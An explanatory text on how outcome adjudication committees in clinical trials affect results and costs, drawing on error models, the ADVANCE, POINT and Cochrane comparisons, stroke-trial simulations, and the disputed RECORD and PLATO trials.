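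If every reader makes mistakes, organisers need to know how much harm the mistakes do and which arrangement of readers reduces them most. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, answer with a simple model in which each patient either had the event or didn't. The false-positive rate, φ, is the share of non-events that assessors call events, and the false-negative rate, θ, is the share of events that they miss. The crucial assumption is that errors are non-differential, meaning that φ and θ are the same in both treatment groups.

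Suppose a proportion p of a group truly had the event. The assessors correctly count p(1 − θ) of the group and wrongly add (1 − p)φ, so the proportion they report is

p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)φ = φ + p(1 − φ − θ)

Subtracting one group's reported proportion from the other's removes the lone φ, which leaves

observed difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ)

If the true difference is 20 percentage points and both error rates are 5%, the observed difference will average 20 × 0.90 = 18 points. If both error rates are 15%, it will average 20 × 0.70 = 14 points. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference will also average zero. When error rates differ between the groups, the φ terms no longer cancel, so the bias can go in either direction.

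### When a second and third reader help

Now let three readers vote independently, each with a false-positive rate of 10%. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

This calculation holds only if the readers' errors are unrelated. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra readers don't improve accuracy.

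Readers who never speak to each other can still make errors on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. For example, four-fifths of the videos from healthy patients might be clear enough that every reader gets them right, while the rest are so blurred that each reader guesses and is wrong half the time. Each reader would then be wrong on 10% of the videos overall. Taking the majority of three readers wouldn't lower that rate, because the majority of three guesses is also wrong half the time.

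Kahan and colleagues represent this with a correlation between the readers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Applying the statistical distribution they used (the beta-binomial) to readers who are each wrong 10% of the time gives these final error rates:

| Correlation of errors | One reader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
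| 0.25 | 10% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

They then simulated trials of 1,000 patients in which the event rate was 50% in one group and 41.2% in the other. With perfect assessment, such a trial has 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With one reader who makes each kind of error 20% of the time, power fell to about 40%. Using three readers raised it to 55.9% when the correlation was 0.10, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when the correlation was 0.90. Even at the low correlation, going from five readers to seven added just 3.7 percentage points.

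Kahan and colleagues conclude that more than three readers will rarely be worth the cost, partly because published correlations between central readers in colitis run from 0.50 to 0.83. But those figures measure overall agreement, which includes cases where both readers are right, while the table above uses the correlation between readers' errors. If two readers are each wrong 5% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and half the patients in the trial have the event, the readers will agree on 90.5% of cases, for a kappa of 0.81, even though the correlation between their errors is zero.

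Whether readers' errors are unrelated or identical could affect the advice. If two readers have a kappa of 0.50 and their errors are unrelated, each must be wrong about 15% of the time. Three such readers would reduce the final error rate to about 6%, and five to about 2.5%, which might justify the extra expense in a trial with a borderline effect. Real errors are presumably somewhere between unrelated and identical, and finding out where would require cases whose correct grades are known.

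When a trial scores videos by majority vote among three readers, it needs the third reader only if the first two disagree, because otherwise the third vote can't change the majority. Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, estimate that a third reader would be needed for 30 to 50% of colitis readings. Some trials use even fewer readings. In PROFILE, a trial in Crohn's disease (a related bowel disorder), one gastroenterologist read every video and another re-read 10% to check consistency, according to *Magnetic resonance imaging-based simplified MaRIA scores are associated with future surgery*.

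### Whether to keep the site doctor's vote

If organisers knew who made fewer errors, they could simply use those people. Usually they don't know. Kahan and colleagues therefore tested a mixed panel of one site doctor and two central readers, deciding by majority, in three situations:

- When the central readers were better (10% errors against 20%), three central readers did best and the mixed panel came close behind.
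- When the site doctor was better by the same margin, the site doctor alone was generally best and the mixed panel came next.
- When the site doctor missed fewer events and the central readers raised fewer false alarms, the mixed panel was best.

At very high correlations the choice made little difference, except that a site doctor who was worse on both counts was still a poor choice alone. The mixed panel never came last, so it is the safer choice when organisers don't know whose judgement is better.

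Gottlieb and Hussain also want to keep the site doctor because this doctor controls the camera. A central reader can't wash away debris or take a second look at a patch of bowel that went by too fast. Gottlieb and Hussain also expect site doctors to score more honestly if they know somebody will check. Ahmad, Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), *The 2 + 1 paradigm*, develops this arrangement for large colitis trials. Both papers rely more on reasoning than on trial results.

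The simulations assume that the site doctor is blinded and has no stake in the answer. But site doctors aren't blinded in open-label trials, and they may have had a stake in the answer at entry to the mesalamine trial. Two central readers can outvote the site doctor if they agree, but when they disagree, the site doctor's vote decides.

### Sending only suspected events

Many trials save money by asking central assessors to judge only the cases that a site has already called events. A case then counts only if both the site and the centre say yes. If their errors are independent, the combined error rates are

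false-positive rate = φ(site) × φ(centre)

false-negative rate = θ(site) + θ(centre) − θ(site) × θ(centre)

When the centre judges only the events a site suspects, false positives nearly disappear because both would have to make the same mistake, but false negatives accumulate because either can miss a real event. Suppose the centre makes each kind of error 5% of the time and the site has a false-positive rate of 10%. If the centre judges everybody, the observed difference shrinks by 10%. If it judges only suspected events and the site misses 20% of real ones, the difference shrinks by 24.5%. This two-stage process does at least as well as judging everybody only if the site misses no more than about 4.7% of events.

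Kahan and colleagues think the process is also inconsistent, because it treats site doctors' judgments as unreliable only when they say an event occurred. They recommend that sites send every case they can't definitely rule out for adjudication. The computerized screening in PURSUIT had a similar purpose.

Their advice is sound for the trials they simulated, where about half the patients had the event and the result was a difference in percentage points. Heart trials usually have far fewer events and report ratios, so the same formulas give a different answer. In this invented trial, 10% of patients on the old drug and 7% on the new one have a heart attack. The error rates are those above, except that the site misses 10% of events.

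| | New drug | Old drug | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 7.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 points | 0.70 |
| Centre judges everybody | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.7 points | 0.81 |
| Centre judges suspected events only | 6.5% | 9.0% | 2.6 points | 0.72 |

The two-stage process is slightly worse on the difference but much better on the ratio. Most patients had no heart attack, so even a 5% false-positive rate adds many false ones, and the second judgement removes nearly all of them. The process also reduces random noise, and the gain in power is equivalent to enrolling nearly 40% more patients. A real committee would probably make fewer false calls about patients who were obviously well, which would narrow the gap. If the site missed 58% of events, as the hospitals in PURSUIT did by the committee's count, judging everybody would again give the greater power. The most important factor is how many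 real events the first stage misses. The cases sent to the committee can't show this, so someone has to review a sample of the others.

### Independent votes or discussion

Committees often settle cases by discussion, which can bring out something only one member noticed but can also lead everyone to defer to a confident colleague who is wrong. In the model, discussion may change each reader's error rate. It may also make the readers' errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of having several readers.

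Kahan and colleagues started from three independent readers with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.50. Under their assumptions, the majority is wrong about 18.4% of the time. If discussion lowers each reader's error rate to 19% but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong about 18.9% of the time, which is slightly worse. If discussion lowers each reader's error rate to 18% instead, the majority is wrong about 18.0% of the time, a small improvement. The model doesn't show which of these a real committee would achieve.

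The TURANDOT results seem to support resolving disagreements through discussion. When the two central readings differed, the original readers and a third agreed on a score by video call. The schemes that used these consensus scores were the most favourable for showing a difference from placebo at the two most effective doses. But Reinisch and colleagues compared the seven schemes after the trial, and a larger effect isn't necessarily a more accurate one. None of the schemes used three independent votes, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of a third reader.

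*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test. The study sought reliable labels for testing AI systems on chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 images, first alone and then in up to two rounds of anonymous written discussion within each panel. The study measured agreement between the two panels, which is more informative than agreement within a panel because discussion raises the latter almost automatically. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, and "any of three" means that a panel reported a finding if even one member saw it.

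| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

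Majority voting beat single readers for every finding, but discussion clearly improved on voting for only two. The reasons for disagreement help explain why. Radiologists mostly disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked them, and the others generally accepted a fracture once one reader pointed it out. Under a majority vote, that reader would have been outvoted two to one. With oedema, the radiologists saw the same faint markings but disagreed about how much was enough to count, and discussion seems to have brought their thresholds closer together. Duggan and colleagues also suggest clearer written thresholds for such findings.

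For cloudy areas, a majority vote did as well as discussion at lower cost. For nodules, agreement fell slightly after discussion, mainly because one panel more often recorded "possible" where the other recorded "absent", and the analysis counted "possible" as present. Keeping each assessor's degree of certainty, as Harrell proposes, would have preserved that difference instead of turning it into a complete disagreement.

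## ADVANCE and the stroke trials: how often adjudication changes a result, and what it costs

A committee can correct hundreds of diagnoses without changing the result of the comparison between treatments. To check whether adjudication changed a trial's result, researchers analyse the finished trial twice, once with the site investigators' diagnoses and once with the committee's. The two analyses differed noticeably in PURSUIT and PARAGON-HF, but in most trials they give nearly the same result, and some researchers have concluded that much adjudication is a waste of money.

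### Two analyses of one trial

ADVANCE followed 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes for about five years and tested two treatments at once. The comparison of a blood pressure drug with a placebo was double-blind, and the comparison of intensive with standard blood sugar control was open-label. The endpoint combined heart attack, stroke, cardiovascular death and serious damage to the kidneys or eyes. A blinded committee adjudicated every suspected event, and staff searched the trial's data for events that the hospitals had missed or misclassified.

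Hata, Arima and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*, give the number of patients with each kind of event:

| Event | Reported by sites | Rejected | Added | Committee's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the endpoint | 2,443 | 366 | 48 | 2,125 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 399 | 93 | 3 | 309 |
| Non-fatal stroke | 576 | 157 | 4 | 423 |
| Cardiovascular death | 487 | 40 | 95 | 542 |
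| Death from any cause | 1,031 | 0 | 0 | 1,031 |

The committee rejected more than a quarter of the reported strokes, but the estimated effects of both treatments changed little. The table below compares these results with those of four other trials. POINT tested adding clopidogrel to aspirin after a minor stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. PROGRESS tested a blood pressure drug for preventing strokes, and SOCRATES compared ticagrelor with aspirin for the same purpose. SHARP tested cholesterol-lowering drugs in people with kidney disease. The figures are hazard ratios (a rate ratio for SHARP) with 95% confidence intervals.

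| Trial | Site investigators' count | Committee's count |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood pressure | 0.92 (0.85–1.01) | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |
| ADVANCE, blood sugar | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) | 0.90 (0.82–0.98) |
| POINT, main endpoint | 0.76 (0.60–0.95) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| PROGRESS, stroke | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.83) |
| SOCRATES, main endpoint | 0.88 (0.78–1.00) | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) |
| SHARP, major arterial events | 0.80 (0.72–0.89) | 0.83 (0.74–0.94) |

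Hata and colleagues found that adjudication slightly widened the confidence intervals for seven of nine outcomes in each half of ADVANCE. Counting 13% fewer patients as having an event should widen the interval by about 7%. They conclude that the committee's main effect was a small loss of statistical power.

The ADVANCE paper also says that adjudication had no discernible effect on the main findings, which is fair as a description of the effect sizes. But the confidence interval for the blood pressure drug includes 1 when events are counted by the sites, and only just reaches 1 when they are counted by the committee. In SOCRATES, the result shifted the other way. Neither shift means much, but one this small could decide the result of a borderline trial like PARAGON-HF.

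Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* that the committee and the investigators in POINT, a double-blind trial of 4,881 patients, agreed on 90.7% of events in the main endpoint, but on only 77.5% of major bleeds and 58.3% of deaths from blocked arteries. The last figure is low because the organisers had added that category to the protocol but not to the reporting form, so investigators could not select it and the analysts had to reconstruct what they would have said.

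SHARP shows that adjudication can take a lot of work to make a small change. According to *Impact of Outcome Adjudication in Kidney Disease Trials*, the adjudicators rejected a quarter of the reported major arterial events. They also reviewed 3,538 other reports and found 194 more events, or one for every 18 reports. They rejected 1% of the reported starts of long-term dialysis or kidney transplants, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

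Some of the similarity between the two columns was inevitable, because 98% of the patients in the ADVANCE committee's count were also in the sites' count. The adjudicators in ADVANCE and POINT also knew the investigator's diagnosis and decided whether to confirm it. In POINT they even read the investigator's summary of the case. Like CHARITY's use of a single reviewer, this makes agreement easier to reach.

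### The ratio of odds ratios

To combine many trials, researchers need one number for how far the two analyses of each trial differ. The usual choice is the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds under the new treatment by the odds under the old one. Then

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from site assessors / odds ratio from the committee

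When the event is harmful, a ratio below 1 means that the new treatment looked better on the site assessors' verdicts than on the committee's. In PURSUIT, the hospitals' figures of 8.1% and 10.0% give an odds ratio of 0.79, and the committee's 14.2% and 15.7% give 0.89. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second also gives about 0.89, so the hospitals' count was more favourable to eptifibatide.

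The largest collection of such comparisons is Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), which covers 47 trials and 275,078 patients. The trials came from many areas of medicine, and all had endpoints that require some judgement. On average, adjudication made no difference to the estimated effect (combined ratio 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.04).

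The reviewers also divided the trials by whether the site assessors were blinded and by how events reached the committee:

| Site assessors | Events the committee saw | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any | 35 | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) |
| Not blinded | Those the site assessors had identified | 10 | 1.11 (0.96–1.27) |
| Not blinded | Those identified independently of the site assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48–1.12) |

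The p-value for a difference between these three groups was 0.03, although no group's estimate differs significantly from 1 by itself. The 0.76 fits the worry that unblinded doctors favour the new treatment, but it comes from only two trials. The 1.11 is in the opposite direction. It could be chance, or doctors may have been quick to report anything suspicious in patients on an unfamiliar treatment, and the committee then rejected the excess reports.

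### Does an average of no difference make committees useless?

About three-quarters of the trials in the Cochrane review had blinded site assessors. Blinding should already make the assessors' errors non-differential, and by the formula from the colitis trials, such errors can only dilute a real effect. If committees had removed much of that dilution, they should have found larger effects than the sites did. The narrow interval around 1.00 suggests this seldom happened to any important degree, so the sceptics have good evidence for blinded trials.

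There is much less evidence on unblinded trials than the figure of 47 suggests. Only 12 trials had unblinded site assessors, and in ten of them the committee saw only what those assessors had chosen to report. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a heart attack, but doctors who believe in the new drug fail to report 20 of the heart attacks in the group taking it. The committee receives 80 cases from that group and 100 from the other, and correctly confirms them all. Both analyses then show the same false benefit, and the ratio of odds ratios is 1.00. The ratio can reveal a bias only if the committee corrected it.

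Other comparisons test for bias more directly. Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, according to a stroke-trial simulation study discussed below. The bias seems to be smaller in cancer trials. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators slightly overestimated how well treatments delayed tumour growth.

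Unblinded assessors are not always biased, however. In MR CLEAN, an open-label stroke trial, one trained assessor who was not formally blinded scored patients' disability. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, found that this assessor gave a worse score than the committee to 7.2% of patients and a better one to 3.4%. On balance, the assessor overstated disability, but equally in both treatment groups, so the estimated effect hardly changed. In the blood sugar half of ADVANCE, the doctors knew the treatment, yet the committee's count was, if anything, slightly more favourable to intensive control than theirs.

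All these comparisons come from trials that had a committee, and the site investigators knew it. They may have been more careful because somebody would check their work. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, call this a "policing effect". It would lead the comparisons to overstate how accurate sites are without a committee. But a committee can also make investigators less selective, since they can leave the sorting to the adjudicators. Without a committee, they might have rejected many of the false events themselves. Only a study that randomly assigned hospitals to work with or without adjudication could separate these two effects.

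### How much bias it would take

Because real examples of biased reporting are scarce, researchers have simulated it. Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, took patient data from five trials and treated the committee's verdicts as the truth. They added errors that favoured the new treatment, removing events from the treatment group and inventing them in the control group, until the estimated effect differed significantly from the original. In the trials with a yes-or-no endpoint, this took errors in 2.1% to 6% of patients. In TARDIS, the largest trial, where strokes were graded by severity, it took 1.9%. In the smallest, with 206 patients, it took 28%.

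One of the trials, ICSS, compared stents with surgery for narrowed arteries in the neck. Among 1,710 patients, the committee had counted 49 fatal or disabling strokes after stents and 52 after surgery. In one run, the simulated biased doctors counted 46 and 84. Across all runs, misclassifying an average of 36 patients moved the hazard ratio from 0.94, close to no difference, to 0.54, which would mean stents nearly halved the risk. The simulated doctors still agreed with the committee on 97.9% of patients, with a kappa of 0.84.

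So when events are rare, we can learn little about differential error from high agreement. The same would be true of graders who match a reference panel on 98% of an AI system's answers when only a few answers contain a serious fault. If nearly all the remaining errors favour one model, they can determine which model appears safer.

Whether the amount of error required is small, as Godolphin and colleagues describe it, depends on the denominator. Thirty-six patients are 2.1% of everyone in ICSS, but that number is equal to more than a third of the 101 patients who really had a stroke. In the other trials with yes-or-no endpoints, the errors equaled 28% to 57% of the number of real events. Doctors would have had to report 84 serious strokes after surgery when there had been 52, and a stroke that kills or disables is hard to invent. Such errors would be easier to make with a vaguer endpoint.

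However, the simulation used a strict definition of a changed result. The published intervals fit a calculation that treats the two estimates as if they came from different patients, which makes a difference between them harder to establish. A more practical threshold is the point at which ICSS would have seemed to show that stents were better. Judging from the published counts, about 20 invented strokes in the surgery group, equal to 1.2% of the trial's patients, would have been enough to reach it.

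Errors that fall equally on both groups are far less dangerous in a large trial. In the same study's invented trial of 5,000 patients, with 1,000 events and a relative risk of 0.82, doctors had to miss 649 events, in equal proportion in the two groups, before the result stopped being significant. In a trial of 1,000 patients, with 100 events and a relative risk of 0.67, missing 15 was enough. ADVANCE's committee rejected the same share of reported events, 15%, so a strict committee could itself make a small trial's result lose significance.

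### Whether the drug caused the event

Most of the evidence above concerns endpoints such as stroke and death, which are fairly easy to recognise. The review by Godolphin and colleagues also covers a harder judgement, from ENOS, a trial of nitric oxide treatment for high blood pressure after a stroke. Investigators and adjudicators rated whether the treatment had caused each serious adverse event, on a five-step scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". They gave the same answer for 54% of events. Kappa was 0.31, even when weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

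To judge whether the drug caused an adverse event, a doctor has to imagine what would have happened to the patient without it, and the records can't show that. Yet the sites and the committee hardly differed on how many patients had a serious adverse event at all. The sites counted 522 in the treatment group and 509 in the control group, and the committee counted 520 and 502. In a randomised trial, researchers can compare these totals to learn whether the drug causes harm, without relying on anyone's opinion of individual cases. Expert graders of AI answers also find it easier to note that an answer left out a warning than to judge whether the omission would have hurt somebody, and they often have no control group for comparison.

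Disability scores are somewhere in between. Stroke trials commonly use the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. In a trial of three drugs in nine European countries, local and central assessors gave different scores to 25.8% of patients, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (2025). All three drugs looked ineffective by either set of scores, but metoclopramide came closer to showing an effect by the local scores, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (0.54–1.00), than by the central ones, with 0.84 (0.62–1.14). That gap is larger than in most of the trials above.

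### What adjudication costs

*Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials* (Godolphin, Bath and colleagues, 2020) seems to be the only attempt to estimate the whole cost of adjudication across several trials. Wandel and colleagues were still citing its average cost four years later. Godolphin and colleagues asked the people who had run the trials how many events they adjudicated, how long each took and what the adjudicators earned. They then added standard amounts of £650 to set up a website, £40 for office work on each event and a £10 payment for each reading.

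The total ranged from £2,733 to £135,627. These are five of the nine trials:

| Trial | Events | Readings per event | Total cost | Verdicts corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CABACS | 34 | One, 10 minutes | £2,733 | 0 | – |
| PROGRESS | 992 | One, 15 minutes | £62,209 | 98 | £635 |
| VITATOPS | 1,260 | One, 20 minutes | £105,391 | 81 | £1,301 |
| NASCET | 436 | Two, 2 hours each | £111,145 | 27 | £4,116 |
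| TARDIS | 1,656 | Two, 10 minutes each | £135,627 | 34 | £3,989 |

The average that others quote, about £2,295 per corrected event, is the mean of seven trials and leaves out the two in which the committee corrected nothing. Dividing the total cost of adjudication in all nine trials by the total number of corrections gives about £1,605. Either figure is an odd measure of value, because the cost per correction rises as the site investigators get better. Using either one also means counting every correction as a benefit, although a correction helps the trial only if the committee was right and the change affects the comparison between treatments.

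These estimates are probably low for a large international trial. They leave out the time hospital staff spend finding and copying records, and they assume office work costs £10 an hour. Hata and colleagues guess that adjudication in ADVANCE cost more than a million dollars, mostly for collecting extra data from hospitals, translating documents, paying adjudicators and coordinating the work. That is roughly $400 for each patient with a reported event, compared with about £63 per event in PROGRESS. Neither figure comes from accounts kept at the time, and Godolphin and colleagues recommend recording a trial's costs while it is running.

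Adjudication cost about £19 for each of the 25,436 participants in the nine stroke trials. That is little for a large drug company to pay to avoid an argument with a regulator. But a publicly funded trial on a tight budget might instead spend £100,000 on more patients or longer follow-up, either of which would certainly add information.

### The sceptics and the defenders

Eikelboom and Yusuf put the sceptical position in the title of a 2023 editorial, *Event Adjudication Is Unnecessary in Blinded Trials and May Be Detrimental*. Some of the evidence came from *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes* (2009), in which Pogue, Walter and Yusuf analysed ten heart trials that their own institute had run, with more than 9,000 events among 95,038 people. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.02. The possible harm is the loss of power seen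 in ADVANCE and PARAGON-HF, which can also make a trial run longer.

Desai and Petrie defended adjudication in the same journal that year, in a paper whose title states that heart-failure trials need it. Both later joined Wandel and colleagues in recommending that organisers decide trial by trial, so the two camps may be closer than their titles suggest. The defenders can point to benefits that a ratio of odds ratios doesn't measure. A committee can spot a hospital that keeps misreporting and have its staff retrained, sort deaths by cause, and find events that nobody reported. It also reassures regulators and doctors who would otherwise wonder about the sponsor's influence. Hata and colleagues, who doubt the scientific value of adjudication in trials like theirs, still think this reassurance was "of substantial importance", though they suspect there are cheaper ways to get it.

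Adjudication provides real reassurance only if the committee would have caught a serious problem. It is fair to assume this for false events, but not for events that nobody sent in. Adjudication can also fail to reassure when a trial is disputed. For example, in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) question the committee's own effect on the result.

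Gaps in the stroke evidence should limit confidence in it. Godolphin and colleagues wrote half of the 12 studies in their 2022 review. Their earlier analysis of 15 stroke trials, which also found no average difference, left out 74 others that might have qualified but didn't supply enough data. Nobody knows whether adjudication mattered more in those trials. Still, they sensibly advise that adjudication matters more where site investigators aren't blinded or the outcome is subjective.

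Trials also have options between adjudicating every event and adjudicating none. In a trial of patients who had survived a brain haemorrhage, Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that routine health service records and adjudicated outcomes gave similar estimates of the treatment's effect. Khan and colleagues suggest adjudicating a small share of events first and continuing only if inconsistencies turn up. In the simulated version of ICSS, the biased doctors reported 130 strokes, 32 of them false. A random tenth of those reports would have contained about three false ones, probably enough to prompt a full review, but none of the three real strokes that the doctors left out.

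## RECORD and PLATO: two trials whose adjudication was disputed

The site investigators' count and the committee's usually lead to nearly the same estimate, and when they do, few people ask who sat on the committee or which records its members saw. Critics asked these questions about RECORD, a trial of a diabetes drug, and PLATO, a trial of a drug that prevents blood clots. The FDA had a second group re-adjudicate RECORD's events. PLATO has had no such review, and the argument over it continues.

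### RECORD: adjudicating an old trial again

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia. In 2007 an analysis that combined 42 short studies suggested that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack. But RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients that ran from 2001 to 2008, found similar rates of cardiovascular events in patients who took rosiglitazone with one of two older drugs and in those who took the two older drugs together.

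But RECORD was open-label and had recorded few events. In July 2010, advisers to the FDA worried that hospitals had missed some events and that staff had mishandled others. The FDA then required GSK to commission a second adjudication of every death, heart attack and stroke. The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the work.

Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, in *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, describe how Duke rebuilt the dossiers:

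1. GSK removed treatment assignments and the names of diabetes drugs from the records before sending them. Duke's coordinators then looked for clues that GSK had left in.
2. A computer program searched the trial's database for signs of an event. The original committee had reviewed only deaths and hospital stays, but Duke also followed up milder reports. Coordinators read the paper forms separately and found another 77 suspected heart attacks and strokes.
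3. The coordinators merged duplicates, which left 1,896 suspected heart attacks and strokes, and asked hospitals for missing documents.
4. Two physicians read each dossier independently, and a panel of at least three settled disagreements. None of them represented GSK or had served on the original committee.

A panel re-read a random sample of 25 deaths and 100 heart attacks and strokes without seeing the first verdicts. It reclassified one of the 100 heart attacks and strokes and changed the cause of two of the deaths. Both deaths were among the first ten it checked, so the adjudicators may have needed practice before they applied the rules consistently.

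The requests to hospitals achieved very little:

| | Deaths | Heart attacks and strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 127 | 70 |
| No reply | 43 | 31 |
| Reply, but nothing more available | 61 | 20 |
| New information received | 23 | 19 |
| Verdict changed as a result | 7 | 2 |

Of the 197 requests, 155 brought nothing new. Some research groups had disbanded, some hospitals could not get ethical approval, and some countries' laws barred access to the records. A trial's charter can require hospitals to send documents while the staff are still there.

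The second adjudication hardly changed the results. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013), in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, give these hazard ratios for rosiglitazone against the older drugs:

| Outcome | Original committee | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
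| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Duke also applied a newer set of definitions that the FDA was drafting, which gave 0.97 for the combined outcome.

### What adjudicators do with an incomplete dossier

The hazard ratios were similar even though the two committees classified many deaths differently. Both committees adjudicated 251 of the deaths, and they agreed on the cause of only 199 (79%). Duke attributed 184 deaths to cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with 131 in the original count.

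Most of the difference came from sparse records. When a patient with cancer died after months without any recorded contact, the original committee tended to attribute the death to cancer, while Duke's physicians tended to call the cause unknown. The analysis plan for both adjudications counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular. Duke's physicians reviewed 314 deaths and classed 77 as cardiovascular, 117 as due to something else and 120 as unknown. Unknown causes therefore accounted for 120 of the 197 deaths counted as cardiovascular in their review.

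PARAGON-HF's committee did the opposite and did not count hospital admissions with too little documentation. Either rule can be defended, but counting unexplained deaths adds unrelated deaths, which usually makes the groups look more alike.

In most trials, errors that make two treatments look alike work against the sponsor, which wants to show a difference. But RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that rosiglitazone was not appreciably worse than the older drugs. In such a trial these errors help the drug pass, even when the adjudicators are blind and impartial.

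Duke's physicians also recorded whether they had enough information to decide confidently, and they lacked it for 35% of events. When the analysts counted only the well-documented events, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.79–1.30). This is close enough to the other estimates to suggest that missing information did not mask a large effect, though the interval still includes a 30% increase in risk.

### Events that never reached either committee

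Duke's search added 11 heart attacks and removed three. Five of the added heart attacks were in patients on rosiglitazone and six were in the comparison group. This is good evidence against the accusation that staff had lost or hidden events that the hospitals had reported.

Duke's program could search only the existing database, so it could not find events that the hospitals never reported. Doctors in RECORD knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and one who trusted the drug might have been slower to suspect or report a heart attack. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unreported events is unknown and that blinding the committee could not remove other biases from the open-label design.

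Duke counted 68 patients with a heart attack on rosiglitazone and 60 in the comparison group. Judging from those counts, only about 16 more on rosiglitazone, with none added to the comparison group, would have made the increase in heart attacks statistically significant. Doctors would have had to miss nearly one in five of the heart attacks on rosiglitazone and none of the others, which is a strong bias. But follow-up for the combined outcome was incomplete for one patient in six, or roughly 740 people, so 16 heart attacks could have gone unnoticed.

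Most FDA reviewers accepted Duke's work but still distrusted the trial. One wrote that "no stone was left unturned" in the review of deaths, but that the design "irreparably hampers" any definite conclusion about the drug's risk (quoted in CardioExchange, *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of*, 2013). The data on deaths from any cause were the most reassuring evidence, because a doctor's opinion of a drug has little effect on whether a death gets recorded. Duke knew whether 96% of the patients were alive at the end of the trial.

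Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, told the agency's advisers that the readjudication was not truly independent and had collected little new information, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. He also said that GSK might not have given Duke complete data and that the FDA should have sent the records itself, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013).

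His colleague Preston Dunnmon saw no convincing evidence of manipulation. Marciniak's own review of the cases also had a basic flaw, because he had apparently removed the treatment information himself before judging them. His suggestion about the records is still a good one, because GSK knew the treatments, had an interest in the result and handled every document before Duke did. Having the regulator or a contractor hold and redact the records would have cost little and removed the suspicion.

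The advisers supported relaxing the restrictions on rosiglitazone mainly because of the data on deaths, according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* (2013).

### PLATO: how many heart attacks did the committee add?

PLATO compared ticagrelor, made by AstraZeneca, with the older drug clopidogrel in 18,624 patients who had a heart attack or were at immediate risk of one. Both drugs stop platelets from clumping. Because the trial was double-blind, critics had less reason to suspect the site investigators and questioned the adjudicators instead.

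The endpoint in PLATO was death from vascular causes, heart attack or stroke. It occurred within a year in 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel, a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.77–0.92). Victor Serebruany, a platelet researcher at Johns Hopkins University, alleged in a 2012 lawsuit that the adjudicators had added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. Doshi (2024) confirmed those numbers from FDA records in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*.

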